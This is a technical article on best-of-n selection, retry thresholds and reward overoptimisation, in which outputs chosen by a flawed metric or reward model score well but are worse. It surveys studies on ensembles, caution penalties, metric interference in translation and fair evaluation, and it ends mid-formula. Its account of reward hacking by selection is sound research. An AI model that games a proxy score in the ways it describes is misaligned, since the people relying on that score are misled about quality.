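Yano and colleagues describe the same four patterns for correct answers and explain how each begins and ends. Best-of-2 beats a single attempt if the metric scores a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time, which a test on ordinary pairs can measure. Whether best-of-1,000 beats a single attempt depends on rare, very high scores, and such a test includes few of them.

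### Finding the best n

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues show that the turning point satisfies

```
∫₀¹ quality(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0
```

where quality(u) is the true quality of outputs whose scores have rank u. The factor in brackets is negative below rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because adding a candidate takes probability from the lower-ranked outputs and gives it to the higher-ranked ones. At n = 12 the dividing line is the 92nd percentile. Quality stops improving when the outputs that gain probability are, on average, no better than those that lose it. In the invented example, the solution is n = 12.5, and 12 and 13 candidates do equally well.

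HedgeTune, their algorithm, solves this equation numerically. It needs only a set of outputs with both a metric score and a measurement of true quality, not access to the language model. True quality is hard to measure. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model, but the n this gives is best by that model's ratings and not necessarily by people's. The labelled outputs must also cover the top scores, because best-of-100 picks from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, but a random sample of 200 outputs contains only about two from that group.

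HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very high λ the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A moderate λ weakens selection without reducing the number of candidates, but choosing λ requires the same labels.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately used a flawed metric. A small model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as true quality. The metric matched those scores except at the top, where a higher metric score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5% of outputs, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards, measured by the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by a set margin. With 50 candidates,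 ordinary best-of-n picks from the top 5% of scores 92% of the time.

In the second experiment, the metrics' faults arose during training. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and very small proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its choices. In half of the runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then chose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell as selection strengthened, a suitable n or λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, ignoring the proxy worked best. These results support tuning the strength of selection, but they share the limitation of other work with gold models.

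Soft best-of-n has done less well in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of metric error.

### How a few extreme errors can use up the whole gain

Suppose a metric measures quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 gets an enormous score by accident, whatever its quality. If a threshold passes the top 10% of outputs, these mis-scored outputs make up 1% of what passes, and mean quality is 1.74 standard deviations above the model's average. If it passes the top 1%, they make up 10%, and mean quality rises to 2.43 standard deviations above average. If it passes the top 0.2%, they make up half, and mean quality falls to 1.68. If it passes the top 0.1%,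 only mis-scored outputs pass, and mean quality equals the model's average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as quality plus an independent error and study the mean quality of outputs above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme ones are fairly common) and exceptional quality is much rarer, mean quality returns to the model's average, because a very high score is most easily reached through a single huge error, which is unrelated to quality. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, mean quality keeps growing.

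Independent errors can cancel the gain from selection, but they can't push mean quality below its starting level. That happens only if the metric overrates bad outputs in particular, as the invented metric does at the top of its range. Heavy tails aren't always harmful. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving if extreme scores are more common among correct answers than among wrong ones.

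Heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to a bell curve. They think the errors more likely depend on quality. In one of their examples, the metric is right on average at every level of quality. Its error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and it makes no errors on the rest. Accepting the top 37% of scores gives a mean quality 0.74 standard deviations above average, but accepting the top 5% gives only 0.34, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

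Many metrics have a highest possible score, such as 1.0 or 4 out of 4, so no error can be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues point out that this rules out their worst case when developers train a model on the score. For selection, a maximum score helps only if it creates ties. Rescaling an unlimited score to between 0 and 1 leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same one. A coarse scale limits the damage because many outputs share the top score. If 10% of outputs get 4 out of 4, the strictest usable threshold still accepts all of them, and in the example with accidental scores only 1% of accepted outputs would be accidents.

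### Does raising a threshold act like raising n?

In theory, further selection can make outputs worse, although none of these experiments raised the threshold of a regeneration loop until quality fell. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives worst-case limits on how much each method can lose, measured by how often its output beats a fresh one. The part of the loss caused by metric errors can grow in proportion to n for best-of-n, and in proportion to 1/q for a rule that accepts only the top fraction q of scores. For that rule, 1/q is also the average number of attempts, and drawing more candidates at the same q doesn't increase this part of the loss. These limits don't predict average quality.

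The invented metric gives a more concrete comparison. The table matches each threshold with a best-of-n that uses about the same number of attempts.

| Pass rate | Average attempts | Mean true quality, threshold | Mean true quality, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 37.3 | 32.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 67.1 | 50.0 |
| 14% | 7 | 80.4 | 62.6 |
| 8.3% | 12 | 73.4 | 67.9 |
| 2% | 50 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 15.7 | 26.8 |

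With a threshold, output quality reaches a higher peak in fewer attempts, because the threshold rejects every low-scoring output. Quality also declines sooner, because every accepted output comes from the top of the score range, including the part where the metric is wrong.

A retry cap can prevent most of this damage, depending on what the loop returns when nothing passes. With a 1% pass rate and no cap, mean quality is 15.7. If the loop stops after ten attempts and returns the highest-scoring one, mean quality is 67.2, because nothing passes about nine times in ten and the loop then behaves like best-of-10. If it returns no answer in those cases, the outputs that pass still have a mean quality of 15.7.

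A fixed threshold also selects most strongly on the prompts the model handles worst. A minimum score of 0.7 might pass half of the attempts at an easy prompt but only 1% of those at a hard one, whereas best-of-n selects equally strongly on both. If the metric's errors resemble those in the example, raising the threshold could improve answers to easy prompts while worsening answers to hard ones, and an average over all prompts might not show the decline.

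## Which changes to the loop reduce the distortion?

Selecting less strongly for the score reduces the distortion, as do separate checks for faults the metric can't detect and returning nothing when every attempt fails. These changes need few resources. Penalising unusual outputs has worked well with weak reward models. Adding more metrics helps less than you'd expect from their number, because metrics often have the same errors.

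### Selecting less strongly

A moderate threshold and a low retry cap keep the loop away from the very high scores where a metric's errors do most harm. With the invented metric used earlier, mean quality was 80 when the threshold let through about one attempt in seven, but 16 when it let through one in a hundred. A developer with enough labelled outputs can use them to look for the best strength of selection, as HedgeTune does. Without labels, it is hard to define a "moderate" threshold, because a score of 0.7 may be ordinary for one prompt and exceptional for another.

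Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, therefore set a separate threshold for each prompt. In their approach every attempt has a cost, and another attempt is worthwhile only if the expected gain in score exceeds that cost. The best threshold satisfies

```
average of max(0, score − threshold) over fresh attempts = cost of one attempt
```

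If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the loop needs five attempts on average. In practice, the spread of scores for a new prompt isn't known in advance, so the method estimates the threshold as scores come in. It starts with a high estimate to avoid stopping too soon. In tests, it matched best-of-n's average score with 15% to 35% fewer outputs. However, the reward model that selected the outputs also produced those scores. Reaching the same score with fewer attempts saves money, but it may distort the outputs just as much.

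*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes a rule that allows at most two batches of outputs. The rule estimates where the best output in the first batch ranks among all the outputs the model could produce for that prompt. If that output is at the 50th percentile, eight more outputs would raise the best rank by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points if it is already at the 90th. The rule weighs this gain against the cost and expected delay of generating more outputs, so a second batch is less likely when the first was slow.

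Translation provides better evidence about quality. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) generate translations eight at a time, up to 512, and note the best score after each batch. They stop when the best score varies by no more than 0.001 within a block of, for example, eight batches. This made QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast and MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast, with nearly all the time saved in generating candidates. With all 512 candidates, MBR decoding took 54.9 seconds per text, including 1.4 seconds to choose the winner.

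No people rated these translations, but the team scored them with several metrics that had not been used to select them. For the translation model Hy-MT2 on WMT's 2024 texts, stopping early lowered the average CometKiwi score, which QE reranking had used for selection, from 0.837 to 0.832. But a word and character overlap score rose from 47.7 to 48.5, and an LLM judge's average penalty for errors fell from 2.37 to 2.06. The later candidates had apparently raised the CometKiwi score without improving the translations. For Qwen3 on the 2025 texts, however, the LLM judge and two trained metrics all gave better scores to the translations chosen from all 512 candidates.

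A stable score isn't always a good sign. If the first batch contains a badly overrated translation, the next seven may contain nothing that scores higher, and the loop will then stop and return the overrated one. The stopping rule also poorly predicted whether stopping would change quality. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged about 0.16 for QE reranking and 0.36 for MBR decoding.

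### Penalising unusual outputs

A metric can be accurate on average and still be very wrong about a rare kind of output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage this can do. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how readily the model already writes good answers:

```
coverage = average of  P(ideal selector returns y) / P(model writes y)
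           over the answers y that the ideal selector returns
```

If 5% of a model's answers are good, returning only those makes each good answer 20 times as likely, so the coverage value is 20. The researchers prove that in the worst case every selection method falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of √(coverage × mean squared error of the metric). With a coverage of 20 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at least 0.11, however many candidates the system draws.

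Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. As n grows, it becomes less likely to miss the good answers, but the possible loss from metric errors grows with the square root of n, so four times as many candidates can double it. Even the ideal n doesn't reach the limit in general, though it does under a stricter condition where no individual good answer is very rare.

The algorithm that Huang, Block and colleagues propose accepts outputs partly at random. It first finds a cutoff using the same equation as the stopping rule above, with a setting β in place of the cost of an attempt. It rejects everything below the cutoff and accepts each other output with probability

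```
(score − cutoff) / (highest possible score − cutoff)
```

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.08, the cutoff is 0.6. The algorithm accepts an output that scores 0.7 a quarter of the time and one that scores 0.9 three quarters of the time. It needs five attempts on average, and no output becomes more than five times as likely as in a single attempt, even if the developer allows thousands of attempts. A plain threshold of 0.8 has the same fivefold limit, so part of the protection comes from not selecting the highest-scoring output.

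The researchers tested the algorithm with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and up to 8,192 candidates. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with single attempts, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the algorithm by 12.4%. The algorithm did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the algorithm, because the researchers used the best β but did not tune n.

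*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this approach is too conservative, because it limits every departure from the model's usual outputs, including good ones. The paper's "caution" method instead lowers the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model. It works as follows:

1. Take a reward model and leave it unchanged. Partway through reading an answer, it has turned the text into a long list of numbers, its internal features.
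2. Have the language model answer ordinary training prompts. Nobody needs to label these answers.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's features for those answers.
4. For each new candidate, compare the predicted features with the real ones. The error tends to be small for familiar kinds of text and large for unfamiliar ones.
5. Subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

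```
adjusted score = score − λ × ‖predicted features − real features‖²
```

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the second network was trained only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test set | Score alone | Score with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
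| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. With 512 candidates in both cases, the gain from caution was 9.6 percentage points. The paper reports a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares the peak result with caution to the final result without it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, since caution can't correct a metric that is wrong about most of the candidates.

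One printed example suggests that some of the benefit comes from catching formatting errors, which a simpler check could also do. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer lacked the final line that the prompt required, which a one-line program could have detected. The penalty also lowers the scores of correct answers that take an unusual approach, and it doesn't catch mistakes that the language model makes all the time, because they look familiar.

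The extra computation per candidate is about the same as for the reward model. Larger versions of the second network predicted features more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because they also learned to predict the features of unusual text.

### Combining metrics

If several metrics make different mistakes, an output that one scores too highly may not score too highly on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues with five small reward models instead of one. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

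With correct training labels and up to 12,500 candidates, all three ways of combining the five reward models' scores avoided overoptimisation. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, averaging eventually made outputs worse, but the other two methods did not. A badly inflated score from one model can raise the average, but the lowest score is high only if all five models score the output highly. As in the original experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment.

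Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and found less support for taking the lowest score, which generally did slightly worse than averaging. How the ensemble's members differed mattered more. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary outputs 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% with five models that shared the same initial training, and to 90% with five trained separately from the start.

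Even the separately trained models overrated some of the same features. When the researchers used them to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly half. When they trained a model to write better summaries, the summaries doubled in length. All the scoring models had been trained on the same preference data, and they made the same errors in predicting what people like when outputs were very different from that data. Best-of-n optimises the score much less strongly than this training did, so a loop would show smaller shifts.

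Training reward models separately takes a lot of compute, and later work has looked for ways to use less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three scoring outputs performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other options, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods make the ensemble members more alike, which is a disadvantage if shared errors are the main problem.

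LLM judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a grounding check does. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the number of independent votes is

```
effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)
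```

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges provided the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would provide only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

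Requiring outputs to pass every metric can still be effective if the metrics make different errors. In the earlier example of a hard prompt, one metric raised the share of correct outputs from 5% to 32%. Adding a second metric that is just as accurate but makes independent errors raises the share to 81%, although the loop needs 20 attempts on average instead of seven. If half the wrong outputs that pass the first metric also pass the second, the share rises to only 46%.

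Averaging makes sense for metrics that measure the same quality with separate errors, but it is risky for metrics that measure different qualities. A summary that scores 1.0 for fluency, 0.9 for relevance and 0.2 for support averages 0.7, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7. Taking the lowest score instead would reject it. Requiring every metric to pass would also reject it, and allows a separate threshold for each metric, which is useful because the same score rarely means the same thing on different metrics.

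### Comparing candidates in pairs

An LLM judge may be better at choosing between two translations than at scoring each one consistently. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry built around this idea, using a method called contrastive round-robin voting. An LLM judge compares every pair of candidates once in each order, because judges often favour one position. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and the system selects the candidate with the highest total.

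For the WMT26 entry, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight versions of every text, revising the previous version each time. Voting picked a finalist from each model, and the judge then compared each finalist with the other model's versions. This took 142 comparisons per text, while QE reranking would have needed only 16 scores.

The team tested the voting on WMT25 translations that people had scored, using eight translations of each text from different systems. Random choice would find the highest-rated translation 12.5% of the time. For English to Russian, voting with Gemini 3.5 Flash found it 36.0% of the time, about twice as often as any trained metric with a reported result. For English to Chinese, voting found it 20.2% of the time and the best trained metric 18.2%, a difference of only four texts. Voting ranked all eight translations much better than the metrics did in both languages,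 but a system that returns one translation benefits mainly from a better first choice.

The WMT26 entry was a harder test for the judge, because successive versions from one model are probably more alike than translations from different systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged its own translations against GPT-5.4's. Reversing the order of the two translations changed its verdict in 10% to 14% of pairs, compared with about half for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A vote produces a winner even when all the candidates are bad, so a loop still needs a threshold or another check before it returns the winner.

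### Hard checks

A hard check is a rule that an output must satisfy whatever its score. It is most useful for faults that the metric ignores or rewards. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that a metric rated as factual, the summaries soon became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes few claims has few chances to be wrong, and every reward model in the ensemble gave such summaries higher scores. A minimum length and a list of required figures would have ruled out the emptiest summaries, whereas adding another factuality metric would not have helped.

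Ordinary code can check length, format and exact figures with very little compute, and a small classifier can identify the language. In translation, a language penalty removed the wrong-language documents that three QE models had preferred. A high enough score can still outweigh a penalty. A hard check avoids this problem, but a faulty one can block every attempt. For example, if a language identifier mistakes correct Indonesian for Malay, an Indonesian customer will never get an answer.

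Hard checks are also metrics and can be just as narrow. A summary may include a required amount but attach it to the wrong charge. A minimum length may favour padding, particularly if the loop tells the model why its draft failed. A check therefore works best when it tests for something the reader needs, such as a payment deadline, and when the model doesn't see the exact rule.

### Declining to answer

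When the attempts run out, the loop can return its best failed attempt or decline to answer. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard prompts, with a cap of three attempts, 54% of prompts get an answer that passes, and 63% of those answers are correct. If the loop returned a failed attempt for each of the remaining 46%, only about 2% of those attempts would be correct, and accuracy over all answers would drop to 35%.

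Declining leaves some requests unanswered, mostly the difficult ones. In the same example, the loop declines 64% of hard prompts and 29% of easy ones. People with unusual problems would see the refusal message most often, so it should direct them to further help, such as a member of staff or the source document. Declining also doesn't prevent false passes, because the loop has already returned those outputs.

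### A configuration for a summarisation service

Suppose an insurer wants to give customers a short summary of each letter it sends them. The letters come from a database that already holds the amount due and the deadline. A reasonable first version might be:

```
attempts:     up to 3, each written afresh at temperature 1
hard checks:  in the customer's language
              between 70 and 130 words
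              amount due and deadline match the database
scores:       every claim at least 0.8 for support in the letter
              summary at least 0.7 for covering the letter's main points
accept:       the first draft that passes everything
otherwise:    show the letter with the amount and deadline highlighted,
              and offer a call with an adviser
record:       attempt number, scores and reasons for rejection
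```

The first draft for one letter might be clear and accurate but leave out the deadline, so a hard check rejects it. The second includes the deadline but tells the customer that the insurer has approved a claim, when the letter says the claim is still under review. That statement scores 0.3 for support, so the draft fails even though its other five statements score above 0.9. It would have passed if the loop had required a minimum average score instead of a minimum score for each statement. The third draft passes every check.

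| Part | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts without feedback | Drafts that adapt to the judge's comments | The model repeats a mistake in every draft |
| Cap of three | Late passes on hard letters, which are more often false | The loop misses a good fourth draft |
| Language check | Fluent text in the wrong language | The identifier confuses similar languages |
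| Word limits | Summaries that avoid errors by saying little, or that add padding | A summary of the right length is vague |
| Amount and deadline | Omitted facts and changed digits | The right amount appears beside the wrong item |
| Minimum support for every claim | One false claim among several true ones | The metric accepts a false claim |
| Separate score for main points | Accurate summaries of minor details | Both metrics share an error |
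| No summary after three failures | Showing the customer a rejected draft | Advisers get more calls |

The numbers are starting points, and the insurer would need to adjust them using its own letters. If half the drafts for a letter pass everything, three attempts produce a summary 88% of the time. If only one draft in 20 passes, that falls to 14%, and most of these difficult letters go to an adviser.

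If the advisers get too many calls, better instructions or a better model would raise the pass rate without weakening the checks. Raising the cap to ten would also produce more summaries. But the extra summaries would mostly be for the hard letters, where passing drafts are least reliable.

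## How should a claimed gain be tested?

Developers should have people rate the outputs without knowing which method produced them, and should compare the regeneration loop with other methods that use the same amount of computation. The score that triggered the retries can't measure their benefit, because the loop accepts only outputs that reach the threshold.

Suppose a faulty metric gives each output a random score between 0 and 1, regardless of the text. Regenerating until the score exceeds 0.7 takes 3.3 attempts on average. The mean score rises from 0.50 to 0.85 and the share of outputs above the threshold rises from 30% to 100%, but the outputs are no better than before.

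A second metric can expose a fault in the first only if it doesn't share that fault. For code, a stricter hidden test suite often works. In translation, the second metric usually belongs to the same family as the first, and Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics overrate outputs selected with other neural metrics.

### Metric interference in translation

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's outputs and evaluates them. Interference is direct when the metric is used to select among finished outputs, as in a regeneration loop, and indirect when it is used to change the model, for example by selecting its training data.

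The team trained versions of a small language model, Gemma 2B, to translate, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked each set either at random or by the examples' scores on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that same metric. The filtered versions scored higher than the random one on most metrics, so some of the gain was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

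The results for English to German were more worrying. Filtering by xCOMET raised the model's xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, which a team that checked only xCOMET would have reported as an improvement, but it lowered COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6.

The researchers then tested MBR decoding with 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for English to Chinese. BLEURT, like COMET, is a trained neural metric.

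| How the system chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Earlier research suggests that when COMET rises by more than one point, people prefer the new system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the gain when COMET was also used to choose the translations. In one of the four translation directions tested, BLEURT did not rise with COMET, which might have alerted a careful developer. But in the other three, both metrics rose whichever one was used to choose. When an LLM judge, Prometheus 2, was used instead, its own average score also rose, while COMET and chrF fell.

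Scores for single translations showed where the disagreement came from. When a larger model replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When the change came from selecting translations by COMET, they moved in the same direction for about 63%, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Selecting by BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, but less. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores, so chrF's low scores for paraphrases can't be the whole explanation.

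### A correction for inflated scores

The team's correction, MintAdjust, replaces the inflated score with a prediction. To correct COMET, the researchers took translations that Tower-v2 had produced without selection and scored them with COMET and four other metrics. They trained a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other four. For translations selected with COMET, they use the predicted score in place of the actual one.

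Suppose a selected translation scores 0.90 on COMET, but unselected translations with the same scores on the other four metrics average 0.86 on COMET. The corrected score is then about 0.86, and calculating it requires no human ratings.

The researchers tested the correction on WMT's 2024 results for 11 language pairs. Tower-v2 with COMET-based selection had come first in the automatic ranking for every pair, but not in the human one. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely the metric's scores and human ratings agree on the confidence that one system is better than another, with 1 as perfect agreement. The correction raised accuracy from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all comparisons involving Tower-v2, and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 when Tower-v2 was compared only with the strongest systems.

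About three fifths of that second gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy was still only 0.27 after the correction. The correction lowered accuracy for English to Ukrainian from 0.81 to 0.72 over all systems. A version using only reference-based metrics, trained on translations from all the other systems, reached 0.866 overall. But the researchers compared 18 versions on the same data, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

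The test covers one selected system and one selecting metric. The four other metrics may also overrate the selected translations, and the prediction would then still be partly inflated. MintAdjust may help rank systems when nobody can rate them, but these results don't justify using it in place of human ratings.

### Comparing methods at equal compute

A loop that makes several attempts has an advantage over a single attempt even if its feedback is useless. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback on 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed, small Qwen models either started afresh or were given the failed program with different kinds of feedback. One kind was a placebo that stated only that the program was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks solved with up to eight retries.

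| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 82.8% |

For the smaller model, retrying with test output seems to add 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt, but it does 6.1 points worse than fresh attempts and no better than the placebo. Models that saw their failed program wrote almost the same one again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between methods were too small to be reliable.

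Verma counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the same tests used to decide whether to try again. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but incorrect solutions that pass the tests could inflate all the percentages.

Other work found feedback more useful. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, a 2026 study of code repair, revision matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models and used fewer tokens for all four, though the two methods ran at different temperatures. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compared giving a model full feedback with showing it only its earlier attempts, using roughly the same number of tokens for each. Full feedback helped two of four newer models and made almost no difference for the other two. For one of the models it helped, however, the run without full feedback used about 23% fewer tokens. Developers therefore need to run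 this comparison on their own model and task.

A comparison at equal compute has to count the text that users never see. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted every generated token, including critiques and checks. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with about seven independent answers. In 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, no method reliably beat a majority vote that used the same compute, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

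A loop can also fail to retry without anyone noticing. Reflexion, one of the methods in that study, prompts the model to rate its own answer as correct or incorrect, and retries only if the rating is "incorrect". The smallest model rated all its answers correct, so it never retried. A test should record how often the loop retries, because otherwise researchers may credit the loop with the results of single attempts.

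A sound test includes several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loop and single attempt | The total gain, including the effect of extra computation |
| Random choice among several fresh attempts and single attempt | The effect of changed settings, such as temperature |
| Metric's choice and random choice among the same fresh attempts | Whether the metric picks better outputs |
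| Revision and fresh resampling at equal cost | Whether feedback is worth what it costs |

A random choice among several fresh attempts is no better on average than a single attempt with the same settings. The developer should draw these attempts separately instead of reusing those from the loop, which stops as soon as one passes. If half of all attempts pass and there is no retry cap, a random pick from the loop's own attempts passes 69% of the time, because half of the runs are expected to end after one passing attempt.

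Comparison with random choice also shows how much of the possible gain a metric captures. If random choice yields a quality of 60 and the best available attempts average 70, a metric whose choices average 62 captures 20% of the possible gain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports this measure for an LLM judge choosing among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and the judge captured 21% of the possible gain.

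*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a metric that measured only each question's difficulty would correlate with human ratings but capture none of the gain.

### Prompts that never pass

A report on accepted outputs alone can make a loop look better by leaving out the hardest prompts. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the loop gives no answer to 200 of them:

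| Method | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 850 | 150 | 0 |
| Loop | 752 | 48 | 200 |

The loop's accepted answers are good 94% of the time, compared with 85% for single attempts. But the accepted answers are mostly for easier prompts. If single attempts at the 800 prompts with accepted answers are good 92% of the time, the loop has raised the share of good answers on those prompts by only two percentage points.

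The share of all 1,000 prompts that get a good answer has fallen from 85% to 75%. The loop has lost 98 good answers and avoided 102 bad ones. This trade-off is sensible for medical advice but probably not for suggested email subject lines. A report should therefore give the quality of accepted outputs, the quality over all prompts and the number of prompts that never pass. If the loop returns its best failed attempt instead of declining, people need to rate those outputs too.

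### Auditing the accepted outputs

An audit starts with a random sample of accepted outputs. The developer mixes them with single attempts at the same prompts, shuffles the order, and hides each output's score, attempt number and method from the raters. The raters need the source document and a definition of a bad output that was written before the audit began. Having two people rate some of the same outputs shows how consistently they apply the definition.

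If raters find 12 bad outputs among 200 accepted ones, the estimated rate is 6%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result:

```
[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

p = 0.06,  n = 200,  z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

The interval for the proportion of accepted outputs that are bad is about 3% to 10%, so the developer can't claim that fewer than one in 20 are bad. Rating 800 outputs and finding 48 bad ones would narrow the interval to between 4.6% and 7.9%. Finding no bad outputs in 200 would still leave rates of up to about 2% plausible.

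The interval covers only the loop's error rate, so estimating the loop's benefit requires a comparison with single attempts. If raters find 24 bad outputs among 200 single attempts, the estimated reduction is six percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 11.6 points if the samples are treated as independent. Using the same prompts for both methods usually gives a more precise estimate. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that rating translation systems on different source texts, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

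The audit needs repeating when the generator changes, even if the metric stays the same. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are good, and the metric passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Then 2.7% of accepted outputs are bad. A better model might produce good outputs 90% of the time, but its bad outputs might have subtler mistakes, so that the metric passes 30% of them. Then 3.6% of accepted outputs would be bad.

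An audit goes out of date when the metric or threshold changes, because a new metric makes different mistakes and a new threshold accepts different outputs. It can also go out of date without a deliberate change, for instance if a provider updates the model behind an LLM judge or customers start asking different questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which combines human and model auditing, likewise assumes a representative sample and a checker whose behaviour is stable.

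### Combining human ratings with metric scores

Human ratings are expensive, and prediction-powered evaluation can make a small number of them go further. People rate both methods' outputs for some prompts, while the metric scores the outputs for all of them. The human ratings then correct the metric's average error:

```
estimated gain = λ × (average metric difference on unrated prompts)
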